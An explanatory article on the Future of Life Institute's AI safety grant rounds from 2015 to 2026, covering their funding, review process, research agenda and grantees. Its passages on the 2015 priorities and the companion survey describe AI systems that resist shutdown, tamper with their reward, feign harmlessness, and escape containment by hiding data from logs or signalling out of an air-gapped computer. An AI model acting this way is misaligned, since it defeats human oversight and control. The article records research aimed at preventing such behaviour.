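# The Future of Life Institute's AI safety grant rounds, 2015 to 2026

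## Who ran the grant rounds, and when?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI). Since 2015 it has made grants for research on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. In each grant round, FLI publishes a call for applications and reviewers help pick the winners. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, paid for most of the first round, in 2015, and for the second, in 2018. A 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, then paid for fellowships and further calls.

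In its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, FLI describes the first round as the first peer-reviewed grants programme aimed at keeping AI safe, ethical and beneficial. The description is fair, though some people had studied the subject before 2015.

### A volunteer institute

Five people founded FLI in 2014: the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who became its president; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Meia Chita-Tegmark; and Viktoriya Krakovna. FLI officially launched on 24 May 2014 with a panel at MIT moderated by the actor Alan Alda (Tegmark, 2014, *FLI launch event @ MIT*). AI was one of several concerns at the launch, where the speakers' subjects ranged from synthetic biology and personal genetics to jobs and autonomous weapons.

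FLI had almost no paid labour at first. According to its annual report, *Making a Difference* (2015), an unpaid board and volunteers did most of the leadership and administration. One of them, Richard Mallah, attended nearly a dozen AI conferences and workshops for FLI while working full-time at a software company. FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, 89% of it on AI research grants.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that added its own money to the first round, saw the advantage of low costs but called the all-volunteer model "somewhat risky" in its account of that decision, *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). For example, it noted that FLI had no public-relations professional on a project that drew a fair amount of press. It also thought the timetable was too compressed. FLI had outside help from Daniel Dewey, a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute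 (FHI), who was closely involved in administering the round.

### January 2015

The first round grew out of a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", which about 80 people attended in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn paid for it, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge University centre he had also co-founded, helped to organise it.

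FLI's programme, published in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), included sessions on AI and the economy, how and when human-level AI might arrive, the law, and whether an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway growth in machine intelligence) was science or fiction. Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion. The organising committee included all three founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind, as well as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google, who together wrote the field's standard textbook. FLI barred journalists and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission, so later accounts of how much the meeting changed people's minds are hard to check.

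An open letter came next, recommending more research on making increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". An accompanying document of research priorities gave examples. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice dated 11 January, reported over 70 signatures from AI scientists and safety researchers. By the end of the year the letter had 8,600 signatures, from a much wider public, and FLI's page for it, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), now lists 11,251.

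The text is mild, mentioning "potential pitfalls" but not human extinction or machines that escape control. This partly explains why its signatories included both Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for years that advanced AI could destroy humanity. A signature is decent evidence that a researcher thought the subject respectable, but weak evidence of how worried they were.

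Musk announced his pledge on 15 January. In Siegel (2015), *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, he said he was committing $10 million to "research aimed at keeping AI beneficial for humanity" because leading AI researchers were saying that AI safety mattered and he agreed with them. FLI's review of the year, *2015* (Conn, 2015), placed the announcement at the end of the conference, but the notice from CSER (2015) is also dated 15 January, ten days after the participants went home. The order matters somewhat because Musk gave the letter as his reason for donating.

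According to Open Philanthropy, the first round could use at most $6 million of the money and had to pay it out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. A project that lasted only one or two years would therefore leave part of the later instalments unallocated. Open Philanthropy's own contribution of $1,186,000 eased that problem and paid for more projects.

In *January 2015 Newsletter*, Galef (2015) wrote that applications would open on 22 January, a week after the pledge, and the first deadline was 1 March. FLI's call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), was blunter than the letter. It said that success in building AI at or above human level would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

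### Who was already doing this work

Academic AI researchers had given the question some attention. In 2008–09 the field's main American society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), held a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Its co-chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell, served on the organising committee for the Puerto Rico conference.

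A few small institutes did the sustained work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed FHI at Oxford, where researchers such as Stuart Armstrong, Toby Ord and Dewey worked on long-term risks. CSER did related work at Cambridge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent non-profit that Yudkowsky had co-founded, was trying to describe mathematically how programmers might get a very capable machine to accept their corrections.

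Private donors and host universities supported these groups. Tallinn, the clearest example, helped found both CSER and FLI. Public agencies such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) supported a great deal of AI research, and some long-established subjects, such as computer security and the mathematical checking of software, would later fit FLI's definitions. But academics could not easily find a grant competition explicitly for AI safety. Open Philanthropy considered the 2015 call the first set of grant opportunities that explicitly sought to fund mainstream academic work on the subject. It was not a neutral judge, since it co-funded the call, but it had studied the field closely enough to name AI risk a priority cause that March.

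The ideas were less new than the range of people who could be paid to work on them. A computer scientist with no tie to Oxford or MIRI could now apply. The Future of Life Institute told applicants that they needed no earlier publications on the subject, because it wanted to draw people into areas they had not had the chance to work in. It also wrote that it wanted to fund research that would "otherwise go unperformed", and that a good candidate for its money would generally be a poor one for the NSF, the US military's research agency DARPA or a corporate laboratory. That is a demanding standard, and it is fair to judge the institute's grants by it.

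### How a grant worked

A request for proposals (RFP) is a public call in which a funder states what research it will pay for and how it will judge applications. FLI's first RFP offered two kinds of grant. Project grants of roughly $100,000 to $500,000 were for a small team working on one problem for up to three years. Centre grants of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million were for setting up a research centre on AI policy.

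Each application had a principal investigator (PI), the researcher who leads the project and answers for it to the funder. The PI first sent an initial proposal, due on 1 March 2015. For a project grant, this consisted of a summary of 300 to 500 words, a draft budget of up to 200 words, and a curriculum vitae. A panel assembled by FLI screened the initial proposals and, around 21 March, invited the better applicants to submit full proposals. Screening first saved work for both applicants and reviewers, since a full proposal takes weeks to write and hours to read.

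Full proposals were due on 17 May. Each included a research description of up to 15 pages (20 for a centre), a detailed budget, a list of the senior researchers' other funding, and the names of three possible referees. Experts in the relevant field then peer-reviewed the proposals in confidence. FLI cited the example of the big American science agencies, which choose their grants in much the same way. A second panel of scientists ranked the proposals, trimmed budgets where it saw fit, and chose the winners. FLI planned to announce them around 1 July, a little over five months after applications opened.

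Grant money usually goes to the winning researchers' universities, which take a share, called overhead, for costs such as buildings and administration. FLI capped overhead at 15%. The cap left more of each grant for research, but Open Philanthropy found that some applicants did not know when, or whether, to negotiate it with their universities.

FLI paid out the grants through a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity. The holder of such a fund recommends grants, and the charity legally makes them, which is why FLI's lists of winners show the sums under the heading "Amount Recommended". FLI ran the competition and advised the fund whom to pay, the fund dealt with the university's grants office, and the researcher reported on progress to FLI. Most payments in 2015 were first instalments, and a project had to go well to receive the next.

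FLI kept the 15% cap and the confidential review in its *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, which had a deadline in February 2026. For longer grants, it initially awarded only one year of funding. By then it could also pay grantees directly.

### The rounds from 2015 to 2026

The table's rows after 2018 come mainly from *Grantmaking work*, FLI's own list of programmes. The 2018 figures come from Conn's *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (2018), and the size of the grants for global institutions comes from Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*, a directory of funding calls. In the 2018 call, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can match or learn to outdo people at all cognitive tasks. A dash marks a figure missing from FLI's list.

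| Year | Donor | Sum | Awards | Stated subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Elon Musk, Open Philanthropy | about $6.7 million | 37 | Keeping AI robust and beneficial |
| 2018 | Elon Musk | $2 million | 10 | Safe and beneficial AGI |
| 2021 onwards | Vitalik Buterin, through FLI | part of a $25 million programme | – | PhD and postdoctoral fellowships in technical AI existential safety |
| 2022 | FLI | $3 million | 10 | Humanitarian impacts of nuclear war |
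| 2024 | FLI | – | 16 | Using AI safely on specific, intractable global problems |
| 2024 | FLI | $15,000 per grant | 6 | Designs for global institutions to govern AGI |
| 2024 | FLI | – | 13 | Mitigating AI-driven concentration of power |
| 2024 onwards | FLI | – | – | PhD fellowships in US–China AI governance |
| 2025 | FLI | – | – | Multistakeholder engagement for safe and prosperous AI |
| 2025 | FLI | – | – | Digital Media Accelerator |
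| 2026 (deadline) | FLI | up to $1.5 million | 16 | Religious projects on the race to AGI |

The first row covers 2015, for which FLI has published more than one total. Its annual report gave $7.1 million, and its current page on the round gives $6.5 million. The figure used here is $6,704,830, the sum of the 37 awards in the annual report. FLI's list of programmes now counts 34 grants for that year.

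The 2015 and 2018 rounds account for at most $8 million of the $10 million Musk pledged. When FLI announced the first winners in *$11M AI safety research program launched* (2015), it planned to spend the remaining $4 million of his money on whichever areas proved most promising. That left at most $6 million from Musk for the 2015 round, and the 2018 round used $2 million.

FLI also makes grants outside its calls to organisations it chooses itself, and it does not accept unsolicited requests. It lists 38 such grants from 2021 to 2025. The list may well be incomplete, since FLI's *2025 Grants* presents its eight entries as only some of that year's awards. The listed grants include general support for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and funding for HITRECORD, an actor-led media company, to make digital content about AI risk.

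Two of the programmes in the table took applications into 2026, the postdoctoral fellowships until 5 January and the call for religious projects until 2 February. FLI lists no programme as open now. The only 2026 entry in its *Archives* of grant programmes, posted in July, records the institutional grants it made in 2025.

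## What did the 2015 research priorities document ask for?

FLI pointed applicants to the research priorities document that had accompanied the open letter, to show them what it would fund. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark drafted the document, with much help from János Kramár and Richard Mallah of FLI and comments from outsiders such as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Russell had also helped to start the letter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015). In *Research priorities for robust and beneficial AI* (2016), FLI described the document as a summary of the areas its grants programme covered, so it is the best single guide to what the first round was for.

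The document's conclusion changed during 2015. The version that the Future of Life Institute dated 23 January ended with the aim of keeping AI "aligned with human interests". Some people had called the agenda "anti-AI" by the time *AI Magazine* printed the document in its last issue of the year, and the authors rejected that label in the conclusion.

The printed version of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) explains the two adjectives in its title. Beneficial AI is good for society, and robust AI is AI whose benefits people can count on: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The paper presents this as an expansion of a field that had mostly developed techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". A better image classifier, for example, serves a hospital and a secret police force equally well. The Future of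 Life Institute's call made this contrast an eligibility rule, excluding projects whose goal was simply to make AI more capable.

### Economics, law and ethics

The short-term half of the document opens with economics. It asks for forecasts of which jobs machines would take over, in what order, and how wages would change. It also asks which policies might help, from apprenticeships to a basic income, and whether GDP per person would still be a sensible measure of a heavily automated economy. It proposes studying people who have never needed to work, from ancient aristocrats to many present-day citizens of Qatar. Some of these groups flourish, whereas unemployment tends to go with unhappiness and isolation, and the research could help explain the difference.

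The legal questions start with self-driving cars. If they halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, their makers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". Liability law could hold back a technology that saves lives overall, because the people it harms can sue while those it saves do not know they were saved. Other questions concern privacy and how a car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property.

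Autonomous weapons get the longest entry. The authors asked whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to ban such weapons, and whether a ban would be enforceable. In the January version, they also asked how to distribute responsibility within a military chain of command. They revised this before publication to ask how to keep responsibility attached to "specific human actors". In the published version, they also raised the possibility that oppressors and terrorists would favour these weapons.

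These questions are worthwhile whatever one believes about superhuman machines, and economists and lawyers were already working on several of them. The document contains more original thinking on computer science, where FLI also expected about half the money to go.

### Verification, validity, security and control

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark divided research on robust AI into four categories. The table gives their definitions, slightly shortened, and the question for each. The security question comes from a longer companion text, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*.

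| Category | Aim | Question | For a robot vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Prove that a system has certain formal properties | "Did I build the system right?" | Prove that the robot collects as much dirt as its specification demands |
| Validity | Ensure that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviour or consequences | "Did I build the right system?" | Make sure that collecting dirt actually leaves the floor clean |
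| Security | Prevent intentional manipulation by unauthorised parties | "How can I prevent unauthorized access?" | Keep a burglar from taking over the robot through the home network |
| Control | Keep meaningful human control once the system is running | "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" | Let the owner stop the robot and change its instructions |

The vacuum cleaner example comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook. The robot's designer tells it to clean up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container. It dumps the dirt on the floor, collects it, and repeats this for as long as it runs. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. The document uses the example only to illustrate validity, but it also illustrates the other parts of the document's scheme.

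### What a proof covers

A verification theorem has the standard form φ → ψ, meaning that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. For the vacuum cleaner, φ might include a flat floor, a charged battery and a working dirt sensor, and ψ might be that the robot picks up at least 50 grams of dirt an hour. Given an exact description of the robot's program, an engineer can sometimes prove the theorem for every floor that satisfies φ, which no number of trial runs could do.

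The robot can fail even if the proof is correct. First, φ may be false. If fluff blocks the dirt sensor, the theorem is still true but no longer applies, and the robot may drive past the dirt and collect less than 50 grams an hour. Second, ψ may be the wrong requirement. A robot that keeps dumping out and re-collecting the same dirt can easily pass 50 grams an hour without making the floor any cleaner.

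"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also notes that the two faults can combine. Suppose the requirement ψ tells the robot to pick up every small loose object, and the assumptions φ include that every such object is rubbish. This works in most rooms. But if an earring falls on the carpet, φ is false, and the earring is lost even though the robot satisfies ψ exactly. An engineer could fix this by keeping jewellery off the floor or by rewriting ψ.

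Concluding that a system's behaviour is good (B) requires three premises: φ, φ → ψ, and ψ → B. Verification proves only the second. People have to establish the assumptions, φ, by looking at the world. Nobody can prove in the ordinary way that meeting the requirements, ψ, makes the behaviour good, because "good" and "beneficial" have no formal definition to reason from. If someone wrote one, it would be a new ψ, and the same doubt would apply to it. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" therefore says that the specification cannot be verified and that validity needs its own research.

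Even the middle step is hard for AI. The document's example of success is seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers had checked mathematically against a complete specification. But conventional software runs on a machine whose behaviour its programmers know, whereas a robot moves through a world its designers know only in part. One option is to prove only that the system acts correctly given the information it has. That is a weaker result than it sounds, because a robot whose blocked sensor registers a dirty floor as clean still counts as acting correctly when it acts on that reading.

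Guarantees are even harder to obtain for systems that learn from examples. Theorists can prove that after enough examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned rule makes mistakes on no more than a fraction ε of new cases. They call this an ε-δ bound. In the simplest textbook version, a learner that chooses among N possible rules, and finds one that fits all its examples, needs about (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε of them. A neural network with a million adjustable 32-bit numbers can represent up to 2 to the power of 32 million rules, so for an error rate of 1% the formula gives over two billion examples. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had this sort of result in mind when they called the necessary samples "prohibitively large". The bound also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones, which is itself an assumption φ that may not hold in practice.

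The short-term proposals for security and control are more conventional. Verified software would remove some of the flaws that intruders exploit, such as Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software that was disclosed in 2014. Machine learning might help detect intruders and malicious programs. For control, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" distinguishes a human "in the loop", who has to approve an action, from one "on the loop", who watches and can step in. It suggests self-driving cars as a test-bed, since a car must sometimes return control to its driver, and asks more generally which decisions in a human–computer team most deserve a person's attention.

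### An old pair of questions

The questions for verification and validity come from software engineering. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits them to Boehm's *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984) and words them as "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?" The US government was already using the terms by 1983, when the National Bureau of Standards published its *Guideline for Lifecycle Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software*. A later standard from the professional society IEEE (2004) makes the same distinction, between software that conforms to its requirements and software that satisfies its intended use. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark give the questions without a citation, presumably because any software engineer would recognise them.

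They also borrowed that field's observation that writing a correct specification can be harder than writing correct code. Boehm (1983) gave evidence for a similar claim in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, drawing on projects at IBM and at his employer, the defence contractor TRW. On large projects, errors in requirements and design outnumbered coding errors and cost far more to correct when found late.

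Boehm advised engineers to make requirements testable. "Real-time response" to queries is too vague to check, so the engineer should write that the system answers one kind of query within two seconds and another within ten. This is good practice, but it does not solve the problem of the vacuum cleaner, where the requirement, grams of dirt per hour, is testable but is not what the owner wanted.

A company that commissions ordinary software can usually reject it or pay someone to change it. The control category covers the case where rejecting or changing a system is no longer straightforward, and most of the long-term half of the document depends on that case.

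### If machines become far more capable

The long-term half concerns systems that learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. The document argues that few people could confidently call the probability of such systems negligible, though it does not claim that they are likely soon. It cites the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. It concludes that a modest investment in research is reasonable for the same reason that people insure their homes against fire.

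The Rutherford story is a chosen example, and it would be just as easy to list experts who promised too much. The insurance argument is better because it needs only a small probability. But an insurance policy pays out a known sum, whereas research on machines that do not yet exist might prove useless. The case therefore also depends on whether useful research was possible in 2015. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" tried to show that it was by going through the four categories again.

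**Verification.** A machine that redesigns itself or builds a successor poses a new problem. Suppose the machine accepts a new design only after proving it safe in T, a formal system with a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. The machine cannot check its successor's future actions one by one, because the successor will face situations the machine cannot foresee. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. Since the successor also writes its proofs in T, the machine would have to prove, inside T, that everything T proves is true.

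Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that no consistent formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A consistent T therefore cannot prove its own reliability either. If it did, it could also prove that it never proves 0 = 1, since 0 = 1 is false, and that is the same as proving its own consistency. T could prove its own reliability only if it were inconsistent, and an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a dangerous design is safe.

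The proof works if the builder reasons in a stronger system than its successor, with an extra axiom stating that T is reliable. But each generation would then have to use a weaker system than the last, which is odd for machines that are supposed to be improving. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark left open whether anyone could overcome this difficulty and whether other methods of similar strength would run into it. The mathematics is solid, but the obstacle matters only for machines that justify their successors by proof. Engineers can avoid it by testing a new system and accepting some chance of error, but they give up the certainty that made proof attractive.

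**Validity.** A wrong requirement does more damage when a more powerful system pursues it, and a broad set of human wishes is very hard to write down. The document's example is a body of law. Translating it into a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how desirable they are, was far beyond anyone's ability. Even a literal translation would work badly, because legislators rely on judges to apply the law flexibly and with some common sense.

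In reinforcement learning, a system learns to earn a numerical reward, so its designers don't have to write everything down. But a sufficiently capable system might manipulate the reward signal directly. The vacuum cleaner would no longer need to dump dirt if it could tamper with the counter that records how much it has collected.

One alternative is value learning, where a machine infers what people want. The authors mention inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system observes someone's behaviour and works out which preferences would explain it. A robot that watched its owner tidy up might infer that she cares whether the floor is tidy. But the method has to assume something about how people turn preferences into actions. The printed document assumes that people are rational or nearly so, and the authors add that researchers could try other models of human thinking.

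The document also called for work on the foundations of reasoning, such as how a machine should decide when it has limited time to compute, or how it should reason about a world that it is part of. Several of the papers cited here came from MIRI. This is the least obviously urgent part of the agenda, and its connection to safety is indirect. The argument is that understanding what good reasoning consists of would help people predict very capable systems.

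**Security.** The document said it was unclear whether progress in AI would make computers safer or easier to attack. It added a new task, designing "containers" for AI systems that might behave badly if they had free access to the outside world. Security would then involve defending against the system as well as intruders.

**Control.** A system that chooses whichever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no fear or will to live. If the vacuum cleaner's score is the amount of dirt it collects, it scores nothing while it is off, so an action that keeps it running scores more. A household robot is too simple to work this out, but a very capable machine might not be. The authors call a system *corrigible* if it does not resist shutdown or correction, and they thought research on how to build one looked tractable.

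By similar reasoning, many goals give a system reason to acquire resources such as information and freedom of action, which help with almost anything. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" suggested studying goals of limited scope and systems that heavily discount the future. A system whose goal covers only the next hour gains little from stockpiling supplies for next year. The document also proposed experiments on simple systems that show these tendencies.

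The document is cautious about the intelligence explosion. To support the research, it quotes the AAAI's 2008–09 panel, reporting both that its members were mostly sceptical that an explosion would happen and that they still wanted more research on how complex systems might behave.

### The companion survey

In its call, FLI described the survey as its most comprehensive list of example questions. The survey keeps the priorities document's structure and much of its wording, but runs to 27 pages before the references. It also shows more of MIRI's influence than the priorities document does. Its compilers thanked Nate Soares and MIRI for their technical agenda, and Luke Muehlhauser for a list of possible strategic projects. Muehlhauser had also commented on the priorities document.

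The section on containment asked specific questions, such as whether an AI could use unusual control characters to hide information from its own log files, and whether a computer with no network connection could still signal to the outside by radio waves, vibrations or small changes in its power use. It proposed repeating the "AI box experiment", in which a person playing an AI tries to talk someone else into releasing it. It also proposed learning from the safeguards on nuclear weapons, such as requiring two people to authorise a critical decision.

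*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* recognised that confining an AI system has limits, because people will eventually want to use the system, and one with harmful goals would have a reason to look harmless until then. It concluded that being able to inspect a machine's beliefs and goals might matter more than confining it. It expressed similar doubts about a popular alternative, an "oracle" that only answers questions. An oracle that came to value knowledge for its own sake might shape its answers to get its users to run experiments for it.

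The document also expressed doubt that formal proof would become affordable in time for the teams closest to building superintelligence, and suggested that better engineering standards might do more good. It therefore asked about ordinary bugs, such as numerical errors that short tests miss and faults that disappear when a programmer looks for them with a debugger. Long sections on forecasting and policy follow.

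The two texts give rather different impressions of the same programme. A computer scientist who found the survey's scenarios of escaping machines far-fetched could still endorse the priorities document, which was the text attached to the letter.

### Where the division breaks down

The four categories overlap, and the document sometimes mixes them up. Its long-term section on validity refers back to strong guarantees for machine learning as an area "highlighted for short-term validity research", but the relevant short-term discussion, including the ε-δ bounds, is under verification, not validity. Perhaps someone moved a paragraph between drafts. The two are easy to confuse here because a guarantee about a learned system is a proof, which belongs to verification, while the reason for wanting it is to avoid unexpected behaviour, which belongs to validity.

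In the survey, the obstacle from Gödel's theorem similarly appears first under verification and then again under validity, as part of the question of whether a machine will keep its goals when it improves itself. Containment is under security, although the authors recommend it for when validity and control have failed. In both texts, low-level security depends largely on verified, bug-free software.

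The four categories are different kinds of things, so one project can easily fall under all of them. Verification is a method, a failure of validity is a kind of mistake, security is defined by the presence of an adversary, and control is what people fall back on when something has already gone wrong. The scheme is still useful because it distinguishes φ → ψ from ψ → B, which people readily forget to do when they hear that someone has proved a system safe.

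Some subjects have no heading of their own. The clearest example is transparency, meaning people's ability to see how a system reaches its decisions. In the priorities document, the word appears only in connection with public debate about autonomous weapons. In the survey, the idea comes up under validity (ethical rules that people can understand), security (detecting deception) and control (how well inspection works for different designs). A researcher who wanted to explain the decisions of neural networks could find support in all three places.

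The same problem arises when learned models fail on new data, and it is more serious there because it exposes a gap in the φ and ψ analysis. Suppose the vacuum cleaner learns to recognise dirt from thousands of photographs of wooden floors, then mistakes the pattern on a carpet for crumbs. One could say that φ is false, since the new floor is unlike the old ones, or that ψ was wrong, since it rewarded accuracy on the photographs. But nobody wrote down what dirt looks like. The photographs stand in for the specification, so verification has no precise requirement to check the robot against. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" discusses how learned concepts might generalise in "radically new contexts", but puts this under long-term validity, while the survey puts the instability of deep learning under control. This is an odd arrangement for a problem that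 already affected the image classifiers of 2015.

Deliberate misuse also doesn't fit any one category. Security covers unauthorised parties, so it leaves out an owner who uses a working system to hurt someone. The document comes closest to addressing such misuse in its questions about weapons and privacy, which it treats as matters of law and ethics.

These gaps mattered less to applicants because FLI's call made any project focused on making AI more robust or beneficial eligible, even if no list mentioned its topic. FLI gave priority to research that would still be relevant if AI far exceeded its abilities at the time, which could include near-term work that was likely to be a first step. An expert in program verification or computer security could therefore apply with a project close to their existing research if they could explain how it would help with much more capable machines.

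## How were the 2015 grants chosen and divided?

Tegmark announced 37 winners from almost 300 proposals on 1 July 2015, in *And the winners are…* (2015). The applicants had asked for $105 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), or about $350,000 each. Roughly one applicant in eight received a grant, and the winners got $6.7 million in total, about 6% of the amount requested.

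### How reviewers judged a proposal

Reviewers had to decide whether a proposal was "topical" and "impactful". To be topical, a proposal had to aim at robust or beneficial AI, but it could come from computer science, law and ethics, economics, or education and outreach. For education, the Future of Life Institute suggested summer schools for graduate students in AI and short courses for journalists, policymakers and philanthropists. A policy centre would list the policies that governments or companies might adopt, work out what makes a policy good (enforceability, for instance), and forecast how AI would develop under each one.

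FLI defined impact as expected good per dollar. It listed eight things to consider, including scientific rigour, the team's qualifications and the grant's effect on careers, but didn't assign them weights. It also asked reviewers to multiply a project's chance of success by its importance if it succeeded. By that measure, a project with a 5% chance of success is as good as one that is certain to succeed if its result would be 20 times as important.

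Dividing a project's rated impact by its cost makes sense for a funder with a fixed budget. If a panel has $300,000 left, it can spend it all on one project that it rates at 5 points of impact, or fund three $100,000 projects that it rates at 2 points each. The three smaller projects total 6 points, so they are the better use of the money even though each is rated lower. But the method depends on honest budgets. An applicant who halves the budget and promises the same results doubles the proposal's score, even if nobody could do the work for that money.

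The 15% cap on overhead also let FLI fund more research with the same money. If a university charges overhead as a percentage of direct research costs, a $250,000 grant at 15% leaves about $217,000 for the work. At a 50% rate, for example, a funder would pay about $326,000 for the same work.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Grants F.A.Q* (2015), applicants could request any sum they could justify. A principal investigator (PI) needed no academic credentials, but FLI would invite at most one full proposal from each PI or closely associated group. FLI described repackaging "relatively mainstream" AI research for the competition as "fishing for money". It said it would not fund such proposals, or renew any it had funded by mistake.

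Full proposals had to explain how the project fitted into the applicant's current research, which helped reviewers check whether it was old work described in new terms. But this is hard to detect from a written proposal, because an applicant who is good at relabelling old work can also write a convincing explanation.

FLI funded three-year projects through three consecutive one-year grants. It told applicants that a committee would probably end some projects early, reduce funding for others and offer additional money to some. Yearly renewal let FLI reassess projects after they had started, but it made hiring harder for grantees to plan.

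### Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000

The first-round proposals included more good projects than Musk's money could cover. Howie Lempel, a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, reviewed the proposals with help from Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI that it planned to recommend a grant of at least $1 million. Its representatives attended the panel's final meeting in late June and settled on $1,186,000, because that would pay for all the proposals the panel considered strongest.

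The fixed yearly instalments of Musk's money made the shortage worse. Suppose FLI committed the full $2 million for the first year, including $300,000 for one-year projects. If the other projects asked for the same amount every year, FLI would commit only $1.7 million for each of the next two years, leaving a total of $600,000 uncommitted. Lempel reduced the problem by helping to spread some short projects over three years. Open Philanthropy thought about ten projects would probably have lost some of their value without his work on the budgets.

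Good Ventures' record of the grant, *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*, dates the award to August 2015, so FLI named the winners before Open Philanthropy had completed its grant.

According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), about eight of the 37 projects had been "below the bar" when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Its grant comes to about $148,000 for each of the eight, almost exactly the round's average project grant, so the estimate is plausible. In 2015, Open Philanthropy thought it very unlikely that these projects would have won grants without its money, but by 2017 it thought FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other grants.

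Amodei also joined the review panel and argued for 11 first-round proposals, ten of which advanced. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that those ten would not have advanced without him. Four of them won grants, the panel rejected four, and the other two were either unsuccessful or withdrawn.

Open Philanthropy took the four wins as a sign that Amodei had improved the selection, and they are some evidence of that, since other reviewers had to agree. But if he also took part in the final decisions, as Open Philanthropy's account suggests, the second round was not an independent check on his judgement. About a tenth of the awards seem to have depended on one reviewer's support, so a slightly different panel could easily have chosen a different list.

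### Where the money went

FLI's annual report lists every recipient and the sum recommended for each. It groups the awards by type of grant, not subject, so the subject headings below are judgements based on the project summaries FLI published with its announcement. "Law" is short for law, ethics and economics.

| Heading | Recipient | Subject | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Learning human values; reasoning in limited time | $342,727 |
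| Computer science | Francesca Rossi, Padova | Ethical principles in joint human–machine decisions | $275,000 |
| Computer science | Percy Liang, Stanford | Detecting when a system's assumptions fail | $255,160 |
| Computer science | Stefano Ermon, Stanford | Probabilistic reasoning with guarantees | $250,000 |
| Computer science | Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | Toy models and formal foundations for alignment | $250,000 |
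| Computer science | Owain Evans, Oxford | Inferring values from imperfect human choices | $227,212 |
| Computer science | Vincent Conitzer, Duke | Moral judgement in AI systems | $200,000 |
| Computer science | Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Acting safely when the unexpected happens | $200,000 |
| Computer science | David Parkes, Harvard | Rules for coordinating many AI systems | $200,000 |
| Computer science | André Platzer, Carnegie Mellon | Verifying vehicles and robots that use AI | $200,000 |
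| Computer science | Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | Robots that explain their actions | $200,000 |
| Computer science | Daniel Weld, Washington | Planning without harmful side effects | $200,000 |
| Computer science | Bas Steunebrink, IDSIA | Guiding self-improving systems by experience | $196,650 |
| Computer science | Brian Ziebart, Illinois at Chicago | Cautious predictions in new situations | $134,247 |
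| Computer science | Fuxin Li, Georgia Tech | Predicting when deep networks are wrong | $121,642 |
| Computer science | Alex Aiken, Stanford | Proving that AI software is correct | $100,813 |
| Computer science | Long Ouyang, Theiss Research | Generating programs from a user's examples | $99,750 |
| Computer science | Benjamin Rubinstein, Melbourne | Testing learning systems against attackers | $98,532 |
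| Computer science | Seth Herd, Colorado | Stability of brain-like motivation | $98,400 |
| Computer science | Paul Christiano, Berkeley | Acting as an absent human overseer would | $50,000 |
| Computer science | Adrian Weller, Cambridge | AI agents that police other agents | $50,000 |
| Computer science | Ramana Kumar, Cambridge | Formal reasoning about self-modification | $36,750 |
| Computer science | Kaj Sotala, Theiss Research | Learning moral concepts as people do | $20,000 |
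| Policy | Nick Bostrom, Oxford | Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy | $1,500,000 |
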